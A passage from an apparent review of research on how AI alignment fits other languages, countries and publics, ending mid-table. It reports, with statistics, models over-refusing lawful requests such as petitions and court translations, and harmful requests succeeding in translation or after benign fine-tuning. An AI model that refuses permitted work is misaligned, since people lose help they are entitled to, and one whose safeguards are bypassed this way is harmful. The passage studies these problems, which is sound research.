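Rounding is a plausible explanation, although Rager and colleagues didn't test it. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01, and Perplexity's training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503. Quantisation would round it back to 0.500. If this happened to enough of the weights Perplexity adjusted, the compressed model would behave more like DeepSeek's original.

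This result comes from one model and one compression method, so it doesn't show that quantisation usually brings refusals back. It still matters to people who run quantised models at home, because Perplexity could correct its own service but not a copy that someone else had compressed and uploaded.

### Which requests Chinese models refuse

Most people who use a Chinese model outside China may never ask about Taiwan or Tiananmen. It matters more to them whether training the model to avoid Chinese politics also makes it less helpful with politics in their own countries.

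Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by giving ten models 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a pension reform. A third of the requests were set in Chinese cities, a third in foreign democracies and a third in invented towns. The three versions of each request differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

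| Models tested in English | Refused about China | Refused about a foreign democracy | Refused about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

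Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. Only the city changed, so general caution can't explain the difference.

The refusals most affect people with a reason to ask about Chinese politics, such as journalists, Chinese people living abroad and human-rights groups. But many more people ask about ordinary politics in democracies, and the second column shows that the Chinese models refused about a quarter of those requests, while the American models refused none. Someone in Toronto who wants help with a petition about Canadian taxes could be refused, even though they have nothing to do with China's rules.

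Chinese rules may not be the whole reason for this. The two small open-weight models refused almost as often, and one is Meta's, though Liu and colleagues' main table doesn't separate its results from Qwen's. American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China. Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused the pattern, since models from different countries also differ in their training data and their developers' other choices.

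They also compared political requests with harmful but non-political ones, to see whether Chinese models were especially strict about politics. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests. With only eight models, a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The comparison between places is much stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

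Refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. Across all three kinds of place, the Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to help mobilise others and 33 per cent of requests for help only with expressing or researching an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles an earlier finding that censors of Chinese social media left a good deal of criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. A trade union or residents' association abroad would encounter these refusals more than a newspaper columnist would.

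When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often dodged a request than refused it. Evasive or heavily qualified replies made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting these replies as failures to help widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English. This is another reason to think that Ito and Takaguchi's search for refusal phrases in Chinese answers missed some of the politics that the Japanese models had inherited.

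It's less clear how much of this behaviour is in the weights that a foreign company would download. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's own filter as refusals, and they say their experiments can't separate the effects of such filters from those of the weights. A company that runs Kimi on its own machines might therefore see fewer refusals than they did. The gap also appears in the two small open-weight models, which suggests that some of it comes from the weights, but we can't tell from the combined figure whether the gap is in Qwen, Llama or both. They also didn't test any model that a foreign company had adapted.

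### Whether other countries' models favour a home audience

Developers outside China might also tailor refusals to users at home. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models and set-ups from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures. They used up to six languages for each model and collected 156,486 answers, of which 3.3 per cent were refusals. They conclude that models' censorship is "predominantly tailored" to each provider's domestic audience, including in the West.

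Some models clearly refused more questions about people from their developers' home countries. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

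Many of the other models had no such pattern, so "predominantly" is too strong. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and the French model Mistral refused more often in Arabic. Even Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, which is popular in China, didn't refuse requests about Chinese figures unusually often.

Noels and colleagues also sorted the refusals by probable cause, which helps to show which ones would persist in a copy of the weights. An error message or a canned reply suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal in the model's own words more likely comes from its training. Gemini's refusals came largely from its filters, so we could infer little from them about its weights even if Google published them. Qwen's were all in the model's own words. Some of these may have reflected a lack of knowledge, because the study also counted it as a refusal when a model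 said it didn't recognise a politician.

Noels and colleagues report that among the open-weight models they tested, only DeepSeek and Qwen, not Llama or Mistral, avoid politicians from their home country. This is consistent with Chinese rules under which models are tested on their unfiltered answers. Western developers have no equivalent political test to pass, and they can put much of their moderation in filters that aren't released with the weights. Llama may still suit Americans better than Indonesians in other ways.

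Models can also leave things out without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues checked which models omitted crimes, achievements and other facts about a person that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. However, it also wrote shorter answers, and most of the models used to determine which facts to expect were Western. For accusations and praise concerning crimes, the models agreed on only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so there is little evidence for China.

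As a remedy, Noels and colleagues favour encouraging countries to develop their own models over strict AI regulation. This would help only if those models really differ from the ones they replace. Some of the 19 Japanese derivatives are registered as "domestic base models" in projects that Japan's economy ministry helps organise, and Ito and Takaguchi urge caution about the label.

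## How well alignment fits speakers of other languages and other publics

If a chatbot explains how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, in English but refuses in Thai, Thai speakers get worse help, even though no government asked for the refusal. A model can also refuse to explain bomb-making in English but explain it in Thai. Most safety training data is in English, so either failure could occur in a language the developer didn't test.

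### Measuring what safety training costs

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter estimate how much safety training reduces a model's helpfulness in each language. They compare two versions of the same model in the same language, the released one and one with refusals removed. They keep the language fixed because a model's Thai answers may be less helpful than its English ones just because it is worse at Thai. An AI judge decides which version's answer to a harmless question is more helpful.

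The Safety Cost for a language *L* is the probability that the judge prefers the version with refusals removed:

Cost(*L*) = P(version with refusals removed beats aligned version | language *L*)

The marginal cost is the difference from English:

Marginal cost(*L*) = Cost(*L*) − Cost(English)

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, counting the two Qwen generations as separate families. They took 100 harmless questions that look dangerous from each of three public test sets and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Including the English originals, each model received 1,800 test questions. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, to cancel out any preference for whichever answer came first.

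Gemma's marginal cost for Thai, for example, is its average Safety Cost in Thai minus its average in English. Its Safety Costs on the three test sets were 38.5, 28.2 and 49.0 per cent in Thai, an average of 38.6. In English they were 21.0, 7.5 and 24.0 per cent, an average of 17.5. The marginal cost for Thai is therefore 21.1 percentage points.

Both averages are below 50 per cent, so the judge usually preferred the aligned version, even in Thai, and "cost" is a slightly misleading name. The aligned version had an advantage because removing the refusals also lowered Gemma's average score on a multilingual test of general ability from 66.0 to 62.2. This drop differed little between languages, and the comparison between languages is the useful part of the result.

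### Which languages lose more

This table gives the marginal cost in percentage points. A positive number means that speakers of the language lose more than English speakers do.

| Language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
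| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |
| Average | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" than English speakers. That is true of Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama's average gap is close to zero, and Qwen3's average cost is higher for English speakers.

They also report a "double penalty" of weaker protection and a higher cost in most of the other languages. To measure protection, they sent harmful requests to both versions of each model and calculated how much alignment reduced the share of unsafe answers. For Llama, alignment reduced the share from 30.5 to 7.9 per cent in English, but only from 34.9 to 16.2 per cent in Vietnamese. The cost was also slightly higher in Vietnamese.

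In the paper's tables, however, only nine of the 20 model-language combinations fit this description, and none of the nine has a large penalty on both measures. Gemma has the biggest cost gaps, but its protection in the four affected languages is within about two points of its protection in English. Llama's protection is four to six points weaker in its three affected languages, but the extra cost there is less than five points.

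Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3 refuses fewer harmless questions in languages other than English because its safety training often fails to take effect in them, and that it refuses fewer harmful questions for the same reason. The Korean results fit this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2 per cent of harmful requests in Korean, against 6.7 per cent in English. The Thai and Chinese results fit it less well, since the unsafe share was the same as in English for Thai and lower for Chinese.

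The same protection can also have a higher cost for speakers of a major language. Qwen2.5 and Gemma protected Chinese speakers almost exactly as well as English speakers, but the cost in Chinese was 5.6 points higher than in English with Qwen2.5 and 16.1 points higher with Gemma. The other two models had lower costs in Chinese than in English.

Refusals explain much of the gap on the hardest test set, where Gemma refused 22 per cent of the harmless questions in English and 53 per cent in Vietnamese. On the other two sets, refusal rates differed much less between languages, but the gap remained. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reasons for its choice were practical detail and broader coverage.

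It isn't always clear that safety training caused these differences. In one of the paper's examples, both versions of Qwen2.5 gave a good checklist for testing security cameras. The judge slightly preferred the answer from the version with refusals removed because it included a few more steps, such as testing the connected alarms. Nothing in the aligned version's answer suggests that it omitted those steps for safety reasons.

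### How far to trust the judge and the translations

The researchers told the AI judge to prefer answers that withhold less and to give no credit for moralising. This makes sense for measuring excessive caution, but a real user might value a warning that the judge would ignore.

To check the judge, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese also compared about 100 pairs of answers. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93 per cent of the time. With a stronger judge, GPT-5.2, the gaps were slightly smaller but the languages ranked in the same order. No native speaker checked the judge in Thai, Vietnamese or Arabic.

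A clumsy translation might make a harmless question sound dangerous. Native speakers gave the Korean and Chinese translations about 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. The researchers also translated a sample of the answers back into English and judged them again, which changed the average result by less than one percentage point. But a translated English question may not be one that a Thai speaker would ask, so the test could miss refusals on local subjects.

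Comparing only answers of similar length reduced Gemma's average gap from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. On 300 ordinary questions that didn't look dangerous, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared and Gemma's fell to 6.2. Qwen2.5's gap therefore seems to come from questions that look dangerous, while about a third of Gemma's has some other cause.

In the cleanest test, the researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, rather than removing refusals from a finished model. They also trained one copy on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples. The Safety Cost was 57.9 per cent in English and averaged 41.6 per cent in the four other languages they could test. English speakers lost the most, perhaps because the English safety examples mainly affected English answers.

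Yoon and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation of their Qwen3 result. But it also means that safety training in English doesn't always do more harm in other languages. Developers would have to measure the gap in their own models to know its direction.

### Protection in more languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested newer models in up to 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests, replaced the dangerous words with blanks and translated the rest. They then filled the blanks with harmful words to test how well the models guarded against harmful requests, and with harmless words to test whether they refused too much. For some requests they also made a local version, for example by naming an extremist group from the relevant country.

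| Model | Harmful requests answered, English originals | Harmful requests answered, translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

A developer who tested Olmo only on the English originals would have thought it perfectly safe. Llama was least safe in English, although Yoon and colleagues had found the same model safest in English. The two studies used different harmful requests, and Neuwinger and colleagues had also changed the wording of the translated requests, so language wasn't the only difference between the first two columns. A developer needs more than one test set to find out in which languages its model is least safe.

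Qwen3.5 refused nearly all harmful requests in many languages and few harmless ones, though on a second test set it refused 17 per cent of the harmless requests. These rates of refusing harmless requests may be overstated, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels. The developers of Apertus wanted their models to stay safe in every supported language. Their newer 8-billion-parameter version answered 1.9 per cent of the translated harmful requests, down from 10.1 per cent in the first release, but it refused 25.1 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 10.2 per cent.

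Training in more languages seems to help. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that English-only refusal training was not enough to make models safe across 12 European languages, even against the same kinds of harm. They also found that multilingual training could improve safety without lowering scores on a general-knowledge test. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their multilingual data made models harder to misuse and reduced excessive refusals. These findings are a reason to hold original developers responsible for weak protection in languages they claim to support, since they can include those languages in the training.

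Excessive refusals can disrupt legitimate work even in well-supported languages. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on criminal-law material in German, French, Italian and English. GPT-OSS refused most often when asked to translate into Italian and least often when asked to translate into English. Writing the instruction in the source language instead of the target language multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A clerk who wants a French witness statement translated into German would therefore be less likely to get a refusal by asking in German.

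### English dialects and national opinions

Alignment can also favour some speakers of one language over others. Ryan and colleagues had models guess secret words from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before alignment, the models did about equally badly with all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one model, Mistral, by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1.

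Alignment helped everyone, but it helped Americans most. Tülu 2 also improved most in English on the reading-comprehension test. Ryan and colleagues trace the models' losses in Bengali to the fine-tuning data, which had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million for Tülu 2 and none for Zephyr.

Ryan and colleagues compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the models they tested moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil.

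They also examined the reward model that scored answers during the training of Starling, another chat model. On 554 questions such as which country has the best flag, the reward model's ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But Starling itself hardly picked up this ranking and still ranked countries much as the original Mistral model did. Biased preference data is worrying, but it doesn't necessarily produce the same bias in the finished model, especially on subjects that didn't come up in training.

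These were small models from 2023, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones. Later studies have tested more languages and asked people about the answers, which gives a better idea of whom the models serve badly.

### Whose judgements go into preference data

Some chat models learn from another model's rankings rather than directly from people's preferences. GPT-4 ranked the answers for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human rankings, but Meta hasn't published them. Researchers have therefore collected public datasets that record who the raters were.

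*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models and rated the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries. Both datasets are much broader than a widely used public one that Anthropic released in 2022.

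| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Who the raters were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | A subset of 28 people did most of the rating |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

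Even these broader datasets leave out many people. PRISM includes people from Asia and Africa only if they speak English. Community Alignment adds French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but developers can't use it to learn what Bengali or Swahili speakers want.

In PRISM, participants' preferences among models varied somewhat by region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues warn that rankings from samples of 100 people are noisy, so these shifts may not be reliable.

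They also simulated what would happen if different groups picked one model for everyone. Models chosen by 100 white Americans did well for the American sample as a whole but served non-white participants worse than models chosen by a representative group of 100. Even the most popular model in the American sample would win only 45 per cent of the time against three others picked at random.

Zhang and colleagues also separately surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Participants read everyday requests, such as one for help with talking to their mother, and chose between four answers. Some answers reflected traditional or religious values and others secular ones. Some stressed economic and physical security and others personal freedom. These value differences explained little of the variation between countries, but people within each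 country disagreed widely.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and personal-freedom side, and they matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of participants. The true share may be higher, because the main analysis left out every choice of the fourth answer, Llama's ordinary reply, and so gave less weight to people who liked what a model would normally say. This leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

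Recruiting more varied raters may not correct this, because raters can only choose from the answers they see. Suppose a religious woman writes about struggling with a loss, and she would prefer a reply that mentions her faith. If all four answers are secular, her choice can't show that preference. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four ordinary model answers included a traditional one only about 15 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Models trained on the more varied answers could learn any of the values tested, while those trained on ordinary answers barely changed.

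A reward model trained on general data can also be poor at predicting what people in a particular country prefer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports how often one such model predicted which of two answers a PRISM participant had preferred. It was right 64.1 per cent of the time for South Africans, 56.6 per cent for New Zealanders and 51.6 per cent for Mexicans, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These differences don't follow a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Even after further training on each country's own choices, accuracy averaged only about 62 per cent. Much of what people prefer therefore seems to depend on something other than their country.

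### Whether surveys measure what users want

Much of the evidence about values comes from giving models questionnaires written for people, as in Ryan and colleagues' work on national opinions. The answers may be a poor guide to how well a model serves its users, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for its views on religion or world politics. A Nigerian who disagrees with a model about trade policy may still be happy with its help on a job application.

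A model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a research review, reports that these answers often differ from the values models express in open-ended conversation. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' cultural leanings changed when the test changed, that their views on a few issues did not predict their views on others, and that prompts could not reliably make them represent a particular culture.

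A model can also match a country's average answer and still misrepresent how groups within the country differ. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as members of different demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' typical score was 0.83 for closeness to each group's real answers, but only 0.06 for reproducing which groups differed from which. For example, a model could get a country's overall level of religious attendance right while wrongly portraying young people as more devout than old people.

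One reply is that a survey can show that alignment changed a model's answers without accurately measuring the model's "true" values. Ryan and colleagues asked models the same questions before and after alignment, and the answers moved in the same direction each time. The training evidently changed something, even if the change doesn't affect most users.

A better method is to ask people about the answers they would actually get from a chatbot, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their participants disagreed about values even in answers to everyday requests, so the disagreement isn't just an artifact of political questionnaires. The results also suggest that national surveys may overstate how much people in different countries differ in what they want from a chatbot.

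In a questionnaire reported in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), most respondents expected to be more willing to use language models for questions involving values if the models fitted their culture better. But people don't always act as they predict. In PRISM, the preferences participants stated beforehand correlated only weakly with their reasons for choosing a model in conversation.

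PRISM asked participants to rate the importance of different qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with ratings that varied widely. All the participants spoke English. People whose languages the models handle badly might answer differently, but they are unlikely to consider accuracy less important. A developer with limited resources to improve a model for Bengali speakers should probably reduce wrong answers and needless refusals before trying to adjust the model's opinions.

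## Whether local fine-tuning can repair the fit

Someone adapting an 11-billion-parameter model can retrain it on survey answers from chosen groups of people in under 15 minutes, on one graphics processor. So far, such training doesn't reliably make models suit their users. Researchers have moved models' answers closer to those of a chosen group, but often by making the answers worse for other people or more alike for everyone. Training on harmless material can also make a model less safe without the person training it noticing. If the training were reliable, it would be fair to blame the people who adapt models for passing on a bad fit.

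### Training a model on the groups it represents worst

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to help the people whose views a model reproduces worst. They used a World Values Survey question that asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They divided respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. For each group, they described a member to a model and had it answer the question 100 times.

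To compare the model's answers with the group's, they measured how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |*H*(*k*) − *M*(*k*)|, for *k* = 1 to 9

*H*(*k*) is the share of people who answered *k* or lower, and *M*(*k*) is the same share for the model. Dividing by nine, the longest possible move, keeps the result between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (all the people at one end and all the model's answers at the other).

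Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, while the model always answers 5. The averages, 5.5 and 5, are almost the same. But *H*(*k*) is 0.5 at every step from 1 to 9 and *M*(*k*) is always 0 or 1, so the distance is 0.5. The measure therefore detects a model that gives middle answers for a divided group.

Bielik, an open model from the Polish group SpeakLeash, did something similar. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 per cent answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 nine times out of ten. The distance for that group was 0.365. The five groups Bielik served worst were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on those groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions. They left out everything about religion so that Bielik couldn't memorise the answers they would test.

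The distance shrank for all five groups, by an average of 16.8 per cent. Across the other 58 groups, the average change was small enough to be due to chance. Someone adapting the model who looked only at these two averages would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The results by country are much less encouraging. The distance grew for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, and the average change across all 23 was a 50 per cent increase. The five worst-served groups were now all Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. For the worst-served group, men aged 65 or over with little schooling, the distance had more than tripled, to 0.439. None of the five American groups had been that badly served at the start. The average distance across all 63 groups rose slightly.

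Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned something about how these Americans answer surveys in general. But the training helped 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, while of the 12 American groups left out of the training, six got better and six got worse. A simpler explanation is that Bielik learned to give higher numbers to everyone. Higher numbers suit Slovaks, whose average answer is 6.4, about as well as Americans, who average 6.7, but they are wrong for the Chinese, who average 2.8.

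The same training method failed on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Its five worst-served groups were all Chinese, and after training on their answers, the model's own answers were further from those of four of the five. Qwen is smaller than Bielik, but it also started further from the human answers and had fewer training examples, so size may not be the reason. The study covered only two models and one survey question, so it can't show how often such training backfires. It does show that anyone adapting a model needs to check how the training affects groups it wasn't meant to help.

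### Closer to the average, but less varied

Training a model to match individual answers pushes it towards repeating the majority's answer, which leaves the minority unrepresented. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question and 40 per cent no, and nothing in the descriptions of these people indicates who would say which. A model that always answers yes matches 60 per cent of them. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time, as the group does, matches only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

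Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each on the survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries and tested it on other people from most or all of the same countries. One score measured how closely a model's answers matched those of the real person it was imitating. After training, this rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. A second score measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training, and all scored below 11 afterwards.

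People gave an average of 3.6 different answers to each question, while the trained models gave between one and two. Sometimes the answer the models kept giving wasn't the most common one among people. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of people chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to a cautious answer that is close to most of the others on the scale. But more than half of the people had chosen "Trust somewhat", so even a model that could give only one answer would have been closer to them on average if it had always given that one instead.

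Training can also flatten the differences within a country. da Silva and colleagues trained six open models, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, on German or Mexican survey answers. They scored the results with a formula that combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

fidelity = (accuracy × variation × pattern)^(1/3)

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's. Variation measures whether the model's answers differ between groups by the right amount, and pattern measures whether they differ between the right groups. The formula multiplies the three, so a model that gives every group the same answers scores zero, however accurate it is on average.

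Fidelity fell by an average of 0.024 after German training and 0.014 after Mexican training. These falls are tiny, and individual results were mixed. Fidelity rose in 21 of the 48 comparisons for the German versions and fell in 23. The study is good evidence that this kind of training doesn't reliably help, but not that it usually does harm.

Training on Mexican data moved the models' average answers 0.038 closer to Mexico's national average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the median score for variation between groups of Mexicans fell from 0.62 to 0.42. The training examples were based on national totals, so the models had little chance to learn how older and younger Mexicans differ. In a side test on one 2-billion-parameter model, training on the full spread of answers preserved more of the differences, so better training data might prevent some of this loss.

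All three studies measured how well models imitate survey respondents, which many people who adapt a model don't need it to do. The results matter more to anyone who advertises a model as representing a nation's values, because a model can get closer to the national average while getting worse at representing people who differ from that average.

### Training on people's choices

Another approach is to train models on people's choices between chatbot answers. Using the PRISM dataset, Oh and colleagues trained reward models for seven countries, including Mexico, Chile and South Africa. They wanted each model to learn what was distinctive about its country's choices without picking up the most extreme ones.

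They start with a general reward model, which scores both answers in each pair. If it already prefers the answer the local person chose, they usually drop the pair, because it teaches the model little about that country. They give each remaining pair a weight:

weight = min(e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β), 1)

Here *r*₁ is the general model's score for the answer the local person chose, *r*₂ is its score for the rejected answer, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β set to 1, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scored the chosen answer half a point below the rejected one, but only 0.05 if the gap was three points. Mild disagreements with the general model therefore affect the result much more than strong ones.

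On a small reward model, the method worked fairly well. Average accuracy across the seven countries was 58.6 per cent for the general version, 62.1 after ordinary training on each country's choices and 63.4 with the best version of the new method. Mexico gained the most, with accuracy rising from 60.9 per cent with ordinary training to 67.7 with the new method. But on a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters, the three averages were 62.6, 62.9 and 63.0 per cent, so the method added almost nothing.

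Because PRISM is almost entirely in English, Oh and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for Mexicans' and Chileans' preferences in Spanish. Someone building a Bengali adapter could, at best, try the method on new data.

The weighting is also a choice about values. A strong disagreement with the general model might be a mistake or a prejudice, as Oh and colleagues fear, but it might also reflect what people in that country care about most. Someone who wants local organisations to decide how a model behaves may not want a general model to determine how much local disagreements count. The researchers also did not train a chatbot with these reward models. The chat model Starling hardly picked up its reward model's ranking of countries, so a better reward model might not produce a chatbot that people in Mexico prefer.

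### How harmless training can weaken safety

People who adapt a model usually fine-tune it to make it better at a task, and any effect on its safety is accidental. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues describe that finding and report a similar one of their own in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025).

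The researchers aligned the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B themselves, so they knew exactly which safety examples it had learned from. The aligned model gave harmful answers to 3.3 per cent of test requests. Fine-tuning it on 52,000 general instructions raised that rate to 32.3 per cent. Fine-tuning it instead on 16,000 chat conversations and their summaries raised the rate to 29.7 per cent, even though learning to summarise chats should not teach a model to help with crime.

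Mixing safety examples into the new training data helped. When they made up 3 per cent of the data, the rate fell to 2.7 per cent for the summarising model but only to 21.7 per cent for the other model. Someone adapting a model could easily add such examples, but would have to test the result to know whether they had worked.

The original alignment also affected how safe the models remained. After the general instruction training, models that Hsiung and colleagues had aligned with 1,000 safety examples instead of about 7,700 gave harmful answers to between 45 and 56 per cent of requests. Models also stayed safer when the original safety examples were less similar to the adapter's data. With 5,000 safety examples and the same 3 per cent remedy, models gave harmful answers to 17.3 per cent of requests when the examples were least similar and 27.7 per cent when they were most similar.

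A company adapting a model could use this to choose a base model whose alignment data differ from its fine-tuning data, but developers rarely publish their alignment data. Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping those data secret, because attackers could use them to find the training material that does the most damage. They suggest that companies offering fine-tuning as a service make the comparison for their customers. A start-up that works from downloaded weights has nobody to make the comparison, so it would be unfair to give it all the blame for choosing a fragile base model.

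### Good advice in the wrong setting

Advice that is right in one setting can be wrong in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) trained four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 proper answers about one subject and tested them on another where the same advice would be wrong. For example, it makes sense for researchers to keep their data so that others can check the work, but a phone app maker that keeps its users' personal data may violate their privacy. The table gives the range across the four models.

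| Subject of the training | Subject of the test | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of women and men | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary adapter would see, because the researchers had an AI model write test questions that closely mirrored the training examples, then made them harder. When they reworded the privacy questions, the models gave fewer bad answers, but still far more than before training. The researchers also found a weaker form of the problem when training on Dolly, a public dataset that adapters use in practice. It contains harmless questions about which option to avoid, such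 as which vehicles might get a flat tyre, and training on 391 of these made models more willing to say which groups of job applicants to avoid.

Someone fine-tuning a model might easily miss the damage, because scores on three general safety tests hardly changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding 50 good answers about privacy brought the rate for privacy back to about where it had started. This is consistent with Hsiung and colleagues' success with safety examples, because they tested plainly harmful requests, which general safety data cover.

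The repair takes little work once somebody knows which subject the model now gets wrong. If the start-up in Dhaka trained its chatbot on leaflets that rightly tell doctors to keep detailed patient records, it would have to think to check whether the chatbot now tells employers to keep records of their workers' illnesses. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that finding the affected subjects in advance is the hard part.

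### Safety losses in published models

Laboratory experiments show what can go wrong, but not what has happened to the models people publish. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) compared 20 altered models from Hugging Face with the aligned originals, using 15 public tests and scoring each model out of 100 on four qualities. The table shows the average change from the original, and a negative number always means a worse result.

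| Original model | Altered models | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests to help with hacking | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
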